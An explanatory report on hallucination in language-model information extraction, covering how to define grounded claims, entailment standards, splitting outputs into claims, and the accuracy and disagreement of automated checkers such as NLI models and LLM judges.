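# Hallucination in information extraction: testing whether a language model's claims follow from the source text

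## What does it mean for an extracted claim to follow from its source?

Information extraction turns text into structured data, such as a list of the people in a news story, a table of who works for whom, or a form with its fields filled in. Large language models now do much of this work from a written instruction alone, but they sometimes return names, figures or statements that the document does not contain. Researchers call this hallucination, and testing for it means checking whether the document supports each extracted statement.

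The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses a news report about air fares as an example. United Airlines says on a Friday that it has raised fares by $6 per round trip, effective Thursday, and American Airlines matches the rise. The completed form has four fields: lead airline (United Airlines), amount ($6), effective date (2006-10-26) and follower (American Airlines). Three of the values are copied from the article, but the article gives the date only as "Thursday", so filling in that field requires working out which Thursday it was. Both kinds of value are normal in extraction, so "the string appears in the text" is a poor definition of support.

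### Labelling a text and writing a new one

Older extraction systems mostly work by labelling words. Given the sentence "Turing was born in London", a tagger goes through it word by word and marks "Turing" as the start of a person's name, "London" as the start of a place name, and the words in between as belonging to no name. Because the tagger only labels words in the input, every name it returns is copied from the sentence. It can mislabel London as a person, but it cannot return a name that is not in the sentence, such as "Manchester".

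A generative model can. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Generative Information Extraction*, write the task as a chain of predictions. If X is the source, P the instruction and Y = y₁ … yₘ the output, then

p(Y | X, P) = p(y₁ | X, P) × p(y₂ | X, P, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | X, P, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

Every factor is conditioned on the source X, but at each step the model still chooses from its whole vocabulary, not only from the words in X. "Manchester" always has some probability, and a model whose training text often mentioned Turing and Manchester together may give it a fair amount.

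Even copying is unreliable. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) note in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* that models tend to "fix" text as they reproduce it, by correcting typos, changing capitals and sometimes correcting factual errors. A model that silently corrects a factual error is no longer reporting its source, even if the correction seems helpful.

In *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, Štulc and Drchal (2026) asked models to list the relevant stretches of a text, each with a short piece of the surrounding context copied from the text, and then searched the text for that context. On average across six datasets, 8.5% of the proposed stretches came with context that did not appear in the text. On legal passages, the figure was 22.4%. Many of these failures may be copying errors rather than invented facts, so these rates do not measure how often models make things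 up.

Ensuring that a model's words come from the source does not guarantee that its claims follow from it. Štulc and Drchal built a decoder that lets the model only reproduce the input and insert labels, and the output matched the input in all but 56 of 255,312 runs. But on a standard set of news sentences, the models labelled as places 31.7% of the organisations whose boundaries they had found correctly.

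When models fill in values from a conversation, a value can also appear in the text without being supported by it. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that 73.2% of supported values appeared in the conversation word for word or nearly so, but so did 51.1% of hallucinated ones. In those hallucinations, the model had copied a real word from the conversation and put it where it did not belong. Supported values such as yes/no settings or parsed dates, on the other hand, may not appear in the conversation at all.

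### Five claims about a bus fleet

So the test has to concern meaning. An invented passage of two sentences is enough to show what that involves:

> In March 2019 the council replaced 40 diesel buses with electric ones. Ridership rose 6 per cent over the next year.

Suppose a model reads it and returns five claims, a claim being one extracted statement or filled field small enough to judge by itself.

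1. The council replaced 40 buses in March 2019.
2. The council replaced 60 buses.
3. The council wanted to cut emissions.
4. The electric buses raised ridership.
5. Electric buses have no exhaust.

Claim 1 follows from the passage. It leaves out that the buses were diesel but adds nothing. Claim 2 conflicts with the passage, which gives the number as 40.

The claim about emissions is a sensible guess at the council's motive, but the passage doesn't state one. The council might have wanted lower running costs or a government grant. The claim that the new buses raised ridership also goes beyond the text, which shows only that ridership rose after the change. Fuel prices or a new timetable could have caused the increase.

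The claim about exhaust is true, but the passage doesn't state it or contain evidence for it. Anyone who knows what an electric bus is would agree with the claim without reading the passage.

### Hallucination, truth and omission

A claim is grounded if the source supports it. In extraction, a hallucination is a claim that the source contradicts or fails to support, whether or not it is true. By this definition, four of the five bus claims are hallucinations, including the true one. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) similarly define hallucinated content in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* as "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and call this the most inclusive and standard definition.

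Ji and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hallucination. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source. For example, an article says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019, but the summary gives 2021. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article says only that COVID-19 vaccine trials have begun, a summary that adds that China has started some contains an extrinsic hallucination. Plainer names for the two kinds are "contradicted" and "unsupported." The sixty-bus claim is contradicted, and the claims about motive, cause and exhaust are unsupported.

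Contradicted and unsupported claims call for different checks. A reviewer can confirm that a claim is contradicted by finding one sentence in the source that refutes it. Confirming that a claim is unsupported requires reading the whole source and finding nothing that supports or refutes it, which is slow in a long document and easy to get wrong.

Whether a claim is grounded is separate from whether it is true. The exhaust claim is true but ungrounded. If the passage gives the wrong number and the council really replaced 35 buses, then claim 1 is grounded but false, and the error is in the document rather than the extraction. Ji and colleagues call agreement with the source *faithfulness* and agreement with the world *factuality*.

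An extractor should leave out facts that its source doesn't support, even true ones, mostly because people will attribute each extracted entry to the source document. They do this when they build a database of what councils have reported, for example, or pull a patient's drug allergies out of a medical record. Adding a true but unsupported fact corrupts the extracted data by creating a false attribution, and the user can't tell whether such an addition is true or false without repeating the extraction.

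Much of the literature defines these terms differently, and the definitions disagree about the exhaust claim. Yang, Sun and Wan (2023), in *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection*, follow other work on language models in using "hallucination" only for statements that are non-factual or unverifiable, so a true addition doesn't count. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, keep the word "extrinsic" but apply it to output that neither the source nor an outside knowledge base can verify. The exhaust claim isn't a hallucination by that definition either, since any reference work on electric vehicles would confirm it. In *HalluHard* (2026), support may come from the documents given to the model or from knowledge stored in its parameters, so a fact learned in training counts as grounded. (Determining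 whether a model read a fact or remembered it is a separate problem with its own tests.) *HalluGuard* (2025) uses the source-only definition, in which a claim is an extrinsic hallucination if its truth depends on knowledge beyond the document.

*ExtractBench* (2026) uses a stricter definition of "grounded": a field's value must be correct, and so must the citation to its place in the document, so a correct value without a citation is ungrounded. One commercial system scored 84.9% when the citation had to give the right page and 46.4% when it had to identify the exact words. Each of these definitions is defensible for some purpose, but hallucination rates computed under different definitions can't be compared.

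Omission is the opposite fault: the source states a fact and the extraction leaves it out. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, building on earlier work by Dušek and Kasner, gives the pair a tidy logical form. There is hallucination when the output does not follow from the input, and omission when the input does not follow from the output. Running the "follows from" test in both directions yields these cases:

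- Each follows from the other. The output matches the source.
- The output follows from the source but not the reverse. Something is missing. An extraction consisting only of claim 1 is like this, since it drops the electric replacements and the ridership figure.
- The source follows from the output but not the reverse. The output has everything in the source and something extra, as when a model repeats both sentences about the buses and adds the motive.
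- Neither follows from the other. Here van Deemter separates outputs that contradict the source from outputs that are merely independent of it. The sixty-bus claim is a contradiction. The exhaust claim, taken alone, is independent.

Van Deemter points out that the second direction of the test, which checks for omissions, makes full sense only when the task is to express everything in the input. Most extraction tasks are narrower. If the form has a field for the number of buses but none for ridership, leaving out the ridership figure is not an error. Omission therefore has to be measured against what the task requires. It also has to be measured separately from hallucination, because a system that returns nothing never hallucinates.

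### Two standards of entailment

All of this leans on the phrase "follows from". The technical term is entailment, and there are two main ways to define it.

Under the strict standard, which comes from logic, a text entails a claim if it is impossible for the text to be true and the claim false. This standard requires no subjective judgment, but Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) show in *Defining Textual Entailment* that it is too narrow for ordinary language. Any competent reader would conclude from "There are Algerians in Paris" that "There are Algerians in France", but the first does not strictly imply the second, because Paris could in principle come to belong to another country. A competent reader would also conclude from "Most of the passengers survived" that some died, although the sentence does not strictly imply it.

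The strict standard also accepts too much. A statement that cannot be false follows strictly from every text, even one on an unrelated subject, and a text that contradicts itself strictly implies everything. In the bus passage, the council replaced 40 buses, which means it certainly replaced 20, so the claim "The council replaced 20 buses" would meet the strict standard. Most readers would take that claim to mean exactly 20 and would call it an error. Korman and colleagues cite a guideline from a later entailment contest that matches this judgment: a report of 30 deaths in a train accident does not entail that 27 people died.

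The other standard relies directly on readers' judgment. It comes from a contest for automatic systems that Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini organised for PASCAL, a European research network, and described in its *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). They wrote that a text entails a hypothesis if the meaning of the hypothesis can be inferred from the meaning of the text, "as would typically be interpreted by people". This standard allows common background knowledge and inferences that are very probable but not certain. One of their texts mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 "that killed" a cardinal and six others, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The organisers marked the pair as true, although in theory he could have been wounded in the shootout and died the following year.

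This is much nearer to what people want from an extractor, but it is less precise. Two judges agreed on only about 80% of the PASCAL pairs. The organisers threw out the rest, then removed roughly another 13% that looked controversial, so about a third of the original examples never reached the contest. The writers had also been told to avoid vague examples, whereas real extractions are not screened for vagueness or controversy.

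By 2011 the usual definition, as in NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), was that a text entails a hypothesis if a human reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". Korman and colleagues found counterexamples to a nearly identical version. Someone who reads "Lions are dangerous" will infer that they are reading something, but the sentence about lions is no evidence for that. Someone who reads "John entered a million-ticket raffle" will infer that John most probably lost, but the text doesn't establish who won. Korman and colleagues propose asking instead whether a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring the claim itself, not just that it is probable, from what the text expresses. They add that the answer depends on who the readers are. A text about ferrous sulfate heptahydrate supports a claim about FeSO₄·7H₂O for chemists,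 but for few other readers.

Among the bus claims, the exhaust claim resembles the lion counterexample, because the reader accepts it but not because of the passage. The motive claim resembles the raffle counterexample, because it is probably true but the text doesn't settle it. With the repair, the two standards give the following results.

| Claim | Strict logical consequence | Typical-reader inference | Verdict |
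|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The council replaced 40 buses in March 2019 | Admits | Admits | Grounded |
| 2. The council replaced 60 buses | Rejects | Rejects | Contradicted |
| 3. The council wanted to cut emissions | Rejects | Rejects, though "most likely true" might let it in | Unsupported |
| 4. The electric buses raised ridership | Rejects | Rejects, though some readers would assume it | Unsupported |
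| 5. Electric buses have no exhaust | Rejects, unless it is true by definition | Rejects, because the passage is no evidence for it | Unsupported, though true |

The standards give the same result for these five, but the choice between them matters for a claim such as "The council's new buses have no exhaust". This claim is about the particular buses in the passage, and a reader can infer it by combining the passage with common knowledge about electric vehicles. It follows under the typical-reader standard, but under strict logic it follows only if having no exhaust is part of what "electric" means. Background knowledge is legitimate when it connects the source to the claim, but not when it supplies the whole claim.

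A strict version of the typical-reader standard works better for extraction. A source entails a claim when someone who accepts the source must, or almost certainly would, accept the claim on that basis. People will still disagree over borderline inferences about motives and causes.

### Splitting an output into claims

Language models often return a paragraph where a tagger would return a name. Suppose the source supports nearly all of this output: "In March 2019 the council replaced 40 diesel buses with electric ones to cut emissions, and ridership rose 6 per cent over the next year." Under the PASCAL guidelines, the whole output is still False, because a hypothesis fails if any part of it cannot be inferred from the text.

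That rule is reasonable for a single sentence but uninformative for a long output. A page with one unsupported phrase gets the same mark as a page that is entirely invented, and the mark doesn't show which parts are unsupported. Yang and colleagues labelled whole passages and failed them for even a minor error. They defend this on grounds of cost, arguing that one verdict per passage is enough if the only decision is whether to discard the answer and try again. But an extraction usually feeds a table or a database, where people want to keep the good rows and drop the bad ones.

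Evaluators split the output into small claims and test each against the source. Before today's language models existed, NIST's *RTE5 Pilot Guidelines* drew the statements to be tested from units of summary content no bigger than a clause. By the time of *HalluHard*, checking such "atomic" claims had become the standard method for open-ended text. Some extraction output is already divided into small claims. *ODKE+* (2025), a system for collecting facts into a knowledge base, extracts each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The system rewrites the triple as a sentence, asks a language model whether the source text supports that sentence, and keeps the fact only if the answer is yes.

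Splitting can also introduce errors. A fragment may lose context it needs. For example, "Ridership rose 6 per cent over the next year" can't be checked without knowing which year came before. The PASCAL annotators had this problem with pronouns, so they replaced them with the names they stood for. Losing the link between two facts is a worse error. If "The council bought electric buses, and as a result ridership rose" is split at the comma into one claim about buses and another about ridership, the passage supports both claims, but the test misses the unsupported part, "as a result". A careful split makes that causal link a separate claim, which is claim 4.

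## How can software check an extracted claim against its source?

Once an extraction consists of small claims, a program has to find the part of the source that bears on each claim and decide whether that part supports it. The extracting model can make the search easier by returning a quotation with each value. In *SAFEPASSAGE*, Barrow, Patel and colleagues (2025) built a checking pipeline on this idea and tried it on legal documents. They call a quotation a "safe passage" if it occurs in the document and supports the extracted value, and their pipeline tests those two conditions in turn.

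### Finding the quotation

The model first fills in a form, giving the field type for each value, the value in a standard format, and a short quotation from the document as evidence. In the paper's main example, the field is a date, the value is year 2012, month 01, day 17, and the quotation is "date of hearing January 17, 2012". The string "2012-01-17" may not appear in the document, so the program searches for the quotation instead.

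The document has "date(s) of hearing january 17, 2012", so an exact search fails even though the model did not invent the quotation. Even with the best models in the study, 5 to 10% of quotations had no exact match. The models tidied the text as they copied it, which Semin and colleagues also noted ("o ctober 2007" came back as "October 2007"), and added or dropped words. Some of the documents mix English and French, and one model changed "(in chamb ers)" to "(in chambres)". OpenAI's o4-mini miscopied something for about 5% of its values, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout for 42%. Rejecting every inexact quotation would discard a lot of good data.

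The second step therefore looks for approximate matches. It uses Smith–Waterman alignment, a method from molecular biology, to lay the quotation against the document character by character, leaving gaps where one text has characters that the other lacks. The score is

score = M / L

where L is the length of the best alignment and M is the number of positions at which the characters agree. In the example L is 35. The missing "(s)" costs three positions and the capital J costs one, so M is 31 and the score is 31/35 = 0.886. The pipeline keeps a value if its quotation scores at least 0.6 and otherwise rejects it as a likely hallucination.

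A cut-off of 0.6 is lenient. One document has "date(s) de l'audience february 2, 2012 july 24, 2012", and the model's copy omits "february 2, 2012". By the same arithmetic, the copy matches 35 of 52 characters and passes with a score of 0.67. The score also treats every character as equally important. If a model copied the hearing date as "january 11" and got everything else right, 34 of 35 characters would match, a better score than the harmless copy received. The pipeline guards against this by sending the document's own wording to the next step and discarding the model's copy.

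The definition of L has another problem. A local alignment covers only the best-matching stretch, so an invented sentence that contains one exact phrase from the document could score close to 1 on that phrase alone, depending on how heavily the program penalises mismatches. Dividing by the length of the whole quotation whenever it is longer than L would fix this.

### Deciding whether the quotation supports the value

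The third step is a test of entailment, and the pipeline can use either of two kinds of checker for it.

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns probabilities to three labels: entailment, neutral and contradiction. SafePassage uses the document's wording as the premise and builds the hypothesis from the field name and the value, as in "Hearing Date: 2012-01-17". It scores the claim by the probability of entailment. NLI models are small by current standards, often with a few hundred million parameters, and are trained on labeled pairs of texts.

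NLI models learn whatever predicts the labels, including shortcuts. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, warn that word overlap alone can sway an NLI model, and they subtract credit for overlap when they use one to score rewritten sentences. For example, the claim "The council replaced 40 electric buses with diesel ones" takes nearly all its words from the bus passage in the previous section but reverses its meaning.

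The source also has to be the premise and the extracted claim the hypothesis, as in van Deemter's two-way test. If the texts were swapped, the same model would be testing for omissions.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose model prompted with the passage, the claim and the criterion. It answers with a label, often after some written reasoning. Barrow and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and put three worked cases in the prompt. In one of them, the extracted value is "Judge: Joe Burrow" and the quotation is "the claimant joe burrow". The quotation supports the name but not the role, so the correct verdict is hallucination. A judge can follow a rule like that from the prompt, whereas an NLI model would need training examples to learn it reliably.

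To compare the checkers, Barrow and colleagues had nine language models extract seven types of field from Canadian refugee decisions. Human annotators labelled 1,500 of the extracted values as supported or unsupported by the quotation, and the checkers had to flag the unsupported ones.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3, an off-the-shelf NLI model | 0.319 | 0.210 | 0.253 |
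| HHEM 2.1, an off-the-shelf hallucination detector | 0.800 | 0.235 | 0.364 |
| DeBERTaV3 tuned on labels from GPT-4.1 | 0.937 | 0.705 | 0.804 |
| DeBERTaV3 tuned on 500 human labels | 0.950 | 0.724 | 0.822 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.878 | 0.782 | 0.827 |
| DeBERTaV3 tuned on GPT-4.1's labels, then on human ones | 0.928 | 0.857 | 0.891 |

Precision is the share of flags that were correct, recall is the share of unsupported values that the checker flagged, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). Without further training, the NLI model missed four in five unsupported values, and two thirds of its flags were wrong. One likely reason is that NLI models learn mostly from sentences, and a hypothesis like "Public or Private Hearing: Private" is not a full sentence. Training on 500 human labels, about two hours' work, brought the same model level with GPT-4.1. Training it first on roughly 40,000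 of GPT-4.1's verdicts took it past GPT-4.1, and 200 human labels were then enough. By the paper's estimate, a GPT-4.1 verdict costs about $0.002, around 2,000 times as much as one from the small model.

The small model's lead was measured on the same seven fields and the same kind of document that it was trained on. Using it on invoices would require labelling invoices, while a judge needs only a new prompt. Among untuned checkers, a prompted model also did better than an NLI model in another study, as it did here. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) compared both kinds of checker with their own labels for 80 claims. A prompted GPT-4o disagreed with them on 5 claims, while an NLI model disagreed on 32 in one configuration and 12 in another.

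A recall of 0.857 means that one unsupported value in seven gets through. The best extractor in the SafePassage study, o4-mini, returned about nine values per document, and about 5% of them lacked support. Over 1,000 documents, that is about 450 unsupported values out of 9,000. The best checker would catch about 386 of these and miss 64, or about one for every 16 documents. GPT-4.1, with its lower recall, would miss 98. Both estimates assume that o4-mini's errors are as easy to catch as those of the other eight models, which may be optimistic, since a better extractor probably makes subtler mistakes. Precision would fall, because there would be fewer unsupported values to find but as many supported ones to flag by accident, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

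SafePassage flags some extractions that are not hallucinations in this report's sense. One model returned "Canada" as a place and quoted "refugee protection division" as its evidence. A Canadian refugee decision almost certainly mentions Canada, so the value is probably grounded and the quotation badly chosen. That is still a defect for a lawyer who wants to click through to the evidence, but counting it as a hallucination inflates the count.

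### Splitting a longer output

To check a summary or a free-text answer, software first splits it into claims, today usually with another language model. Metropolitansky and Larson's splitter, Claimify, works in four stages.

1. A program cuts the text into sentences and attaches some neighbouring sentences to each as context.
2. A language model discards sentences that contain nothing checkable and trims the uncheckable parts from the rest.
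3. The model looks for ambiguity. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. If the context doesn't settle the matter, Claimify leaves the sentence out.
4. The model rewrites what remains as claims that stand alone. It puts any context it has inferred in brackets, because inferred context is less reliable than what the text states.

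With the models they tested, the third stage excluded at most 5.4% of sentences.

The splitter is also a generative model, so it can add information that wasn't in the text. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four splitters on the same collection of chatbot answers and checked whether each claim followed from its source sentence, read in context. The share that did was 99% for Claimify and VeriScore, 96.6% for SAFE, and 89.1% for DnD. Testing an extractor with DnD would therefore mean judging the extractor partly on claims it never made, about one in nine of the total.

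Splitting also has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into a claim about each state, and Metropolitansky and Larson point out that one could continue until reaching "California exists". Their entailment comparison included 27,717 claims from DnD and 7,420 from VeriScore. In *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) conclude that claim-level results are not interchangeable when the splitting rules differ, because the rules determine both which claims are scored and the total used as the denominator.

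Two studies appear to conflict on whether splitting makes the verdicts more accurate. In *REFCHECKER*, Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) split 2,100 model responses into triples, the format that ODKE+ uses, and ran seven checkers on them. Checking triples scored about 10 points higher in macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) than checking whole responses, and checking sentences scored 5 points higher. Checking short phrases scored 3.5 points lower than checking sentences, partly because the phrases overlapped. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 split claims further before checking, and scores barely changed, from 86.1 to 85.9 for GPT-5.2 and from 76.1 to 76.6 for GPT-4o.

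Much of the difference comes from what each group started with. Hu and colleagues started with full responses, where one wrong detail is easy to miss among many right ones, while Si and colleagues started with individual claims. This suggests that it is worth splitting a paragraph before checking it, but probably not worth splitting a filled field further.

### From claims back to the whole output

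Sometimes the question is whether an entire extraction is clean, for instance when a form goes straight into a database with no one reviewing the fields. An early answer came from George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*. They split a summary into claims, gave each claim and its source to GPT-4, and took the probability that the model assigned to the word "Yes" as the probability that the source supports the claim. They then multiplied:

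P(summary) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim n)

If the product is too low, the summary counts as hallucinated. (The paper has "greater than" the threshold, which must be a slip.)

Suppose a summary contains ten claims and each has a 0.95 chance of being supported. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the summary has about a 40% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, even though each claim looks safe. With twenty such claims, the product falls to about 0.36. A single threshold on the product will therefore flag long summaries more often than short ones, even if their claims are equally reliable.

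Multiplying the claims' probabilities gives the chance of an error-free summary only if the claims are right or wrong independently, which George and Stuhlmüller assume "for simplicity". Real errors tend to occur together. If a model takes the wrong year from the top of a report, every dated claim below it will be wrong. Without the independence assumption, ten claims that each have a 0.95 chance of being right could give an error-free summary with a probability anywhere from 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50, if the errors never overlap, to 0.95, if they all coincide. The expected number of unsupported claims is 0.5 in every case, because expectations add up whether or not the errors are linked. The sum of the individual error probabilities is therefore safer to report than the product.

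The method was 76.2% accurate on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark of summaries, half of which contain a planted error. That was a record in 2023, but GPT-4 scored 75.5% when asked to reason about the whole summary at once. Splitting the summary helped the weaker GPT-3.5 much more, raising its accuracy from 61.2% to 71.2%.

George and Stuhlmüller had models summarise sets of eight research abstracts and had GPT-4 judge whether the abstracts supported the claims in the summaries. They then reviewed about a hundred of its verdicts, and agreed with all of the "supported" verdicts and 66% of the "unsupported" ones. They thought they would have missed some of the errors GPT-4 caught. For example, one summary reported that a certain group of family doctors had secured shorter waiting times for patients, when the abstract said only that the study had investigated whether they did.

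### How accurate are current checkers?

Si and colleagues compared checkers on twelve sets of human-labelled claims, covering summaries, search-based answers, dialogue and other material. They used a version of the data that earlier researchers had cleaned by removing ambiguous and mislabelled examples. The scores are macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Checker | Type | Average | Multi-step claims (HoVer) |
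|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | Specialised, 8 billion parameters | 86.4 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | LLM judge | 86.1 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | LLM judge | 84.4 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MiniCheck | Specialised, 7 billion parameters | 80.7 | 74.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | LLM judge | 76.8 | 76.7 |
| AlignScore | Specialised, 355 million parameters | 75.6 | 73.3 |

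FaithLens, the model that Si and colleagues trained, explains its verdicts. Its training reward depended partly on whether a weaker model could use the explanation to reach the right label. FaithLens cost about $0.10 to run on 1,200 samples, against $15.30 for GPT-5.2. The two DeepSeek rows suggest that letting a judge reason before it answers can raise its score by several points. The averages also hide a lot of variation between datasets, with GPT-5.2 scoring 93.5 on one and about 73 on another, made up of news summaries.

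A single score also doesn't show which mistakes a checker makes. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-6-sol against several "decision models", which choose among fixed labels and return a probability for each without writing any text. One part of the test used 2,675 answers, summaries and descriptions from RAGTruth, a collection in which human annotators had marked content that the source contradicted or did not support. Three checkers each scored about 82.6% on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad responses caught and the share of good ones passed.

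The three were level, but they differed in how often they missed hallucinations and how often they raised false alarms. gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% of the hallucinated responses and raised false alarms on 28.8% of the clean ones. The decision model pplx missed 31.5% and raised false alarms on 3.2%, while jev missed 20.6% and raised false alarms on 14.4%.

Suppose those error rates held for a batch of 1,000 extracted claims, 50 of them unsupported. gpt-6-sol would catch 47 of the 50 but also flag 274 supported claims, while pplx would catch 34 and flag 30 supported claims. gpt-6-sol suits a hospital where a person will review every flag, and pplx suits a pipeline that deletes flagged entries automatically. Either checker's flag count has to be corrected for the checker's errors before it can be used as a hallucination rate.

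Filtering verdicts by the checker's confidence helps less than one would hope. On average across the five kinds of hallucination in the study, gpt-6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. The decision models were mostly better calibrated, and Liu and colleagues made some use of this by letting pplx decide most cases and passing its least confident ones to another decision model. This raised balanced accuracy on the RAGTruth responses to 84.6% at a small fraction of gpt-6-sol's cost. They chose the share of cases to pass on using the same data, but choosing it on held-out data lowered the accuracy by at most about half a point.

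Comparing scores from different papers can mislead, even when the papers use the same dataset. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 macro-F1 on the RAGTruth portion of Si and colleagues' test, while the newer gpt-6-sol scored 78.9 on RAGTruth in Liu and colleagues' study. The lower score doesn't mean that judges got worse, because the two studies used different prompts and handled labels differently. One also asked about individual claims and the other about whole responses, where a single bad phrase decides the label. The scoring rule can also change the score greatly within one format. Belikova and Rykov scored one prediction of which words in a text were hallucinated and got anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the labels and the metric worked by character, word, entity or sentence.

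*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) argues, based on a human review of the disputed cases, that some of the remaining "errors" are mistakes in the human labels.

### When two checkers disagree

Two checkers can also find support for nearly the same share of claims while disagreeing about a quarter of them. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small language model write research briefs with citations, then used a DeBERTa-v3 NLI model and HHEM 2.1 to check each of 9,226 claims against its cited source. Both checkers are closely related to the two that did badly off the shelf on the refugee decisions. The NLI model found support for 51.2% of the claims and HHEM for 52.1%.

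Despite those similar totals, the checkers gave the same verdict on only 74.9% of claims. The NLI model alone classified about 1,100 claims as supported, and HHEM alone classified about 1,200 as supported, so the disagreements nearly cancelled out.

Even 74.9% flatters them. Two checkers that each said "supported" about half the time at random would agree on about half the claims. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, takes this into account:

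κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.512 × 0.521 + 0.488 × 0.479 ≈ 0.50, so κ = (0.749 − 0.50) / 0.50 ≈ 0.50. The checkers' agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect, which is poor for a user who wants to know which entries to delete. At least one checker is wrong on every disputed claim, but Chaganti had no human labels for these claims, so the data can't show which.

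An NLI model returns a probability, so someone also has to choose the threshold above which a claim counts as supported. Chaganti used 0.5 and then tried other values with the same claims and checker. When the writing model received the right papers but only the first 400 characters of each, the share of supported claims was 49% at a threshold of 0.3, 37% at 0.5 and 28% at 0.7.

Comparisons between support rates were more consistent across checkers and thresholds than the rates themselves. Showing the model 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400 raised the support rate at every threshold under both checkers. But with 1,500 characters, briefs based on the right papers and briefs based on search results scored within 0.001 of each other under the NLI model and 0.038 apart under HHEM. A large difference between two extractors will probably remain if the checker changes, but a difference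 of two or three points may not.

### Where the checks fail

The simplest failure is a genuine quotation that doesn't support the extracted value. In the SafePassage data, one model reported that a hearing was private and quoted "date(s) of hearing". Another gave "iad file no." as the name of an organisation. Both quotations appear in the documents, so they pass the alignment step, and only the entailment step can catch the errors.

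The entailment step can miss errors of this kind because it receives only the quotation. If a document says "The claimant denied that the hearing was held on 17 January", a model might quote "the hearing was held on 17 January". That fragment matches the source exactly and supports the date. In contracts, the missing context can be far from the quotation, as when an early clause sets a fee and a later amendment changes it. Barrow and colleagues' prompt makes this problem more likely by asking for minimal quotations, the value plus one or two neighbouring words. Using longer quotations or giving the checker the paragraph around the match would catch many such cases, though either would require processing slightly more text.

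When evidence is spread over several passages, a checker can make the opposite error and reject a grounded claim. The bus passage supports the claim "Ridership rose in the year after March 2019" only when its two sentences are read together, because one gives the date and the other says that ridership rose "over the next year". A pipeline that accepts only one short quotation as evidence may reject this claim. A small checker may make the same error on a long document. Hu and colleagues had to cut long sources into windows of around 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to fit their small NLI models, and Chaganti's NLI checker took the best score from any one window. If no single window contains enough evidence, even the best score is low. The HoVer column in the table above covers claims that require combining evidence in several steps. Most of the checkers in the table scored lower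 on HoVer than on average, and MiniCheck scored almost six points lower.

Terse values fail for a different reason: they are ambiguous. "Date: 2012-01-17" could be the date of the hearing, the decision or the claimant's arrival, and a passage that gives this date for any of them would seem to support it. Writing the claim out as a full sentence before checking it, such as "The hearing took place on 17 January 2012", fixes this. ODKE+ does the same with its triples. But if the template adds anything the field wasn't meant to include, correct values will look unsupported.

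### When the judge shares the extractor's mistakes

A second checker might catch the failures described so far, but not an error that the extractor and the judge share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

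Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to judge the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was largest for models from the judge's own family. The models answered these questions from memory, and a judge that can read the source is less likely to make this mistake. But the extractor could read the source too, and if it misread an ambiguous table heading, a closely related judge may well misread it the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, raises this concern about GPT-based judges scoring clinical text that GPT models wrote.

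Adding more judges is the obvious response, and it helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 entailment questions, each with labels from 100 people. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote matched the most common human label 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so these accuracies are lower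 than would be expected on routine extraction, but the difficulty of the questions explained only a small part of the gap in accuracy between the real panel and an independent one.

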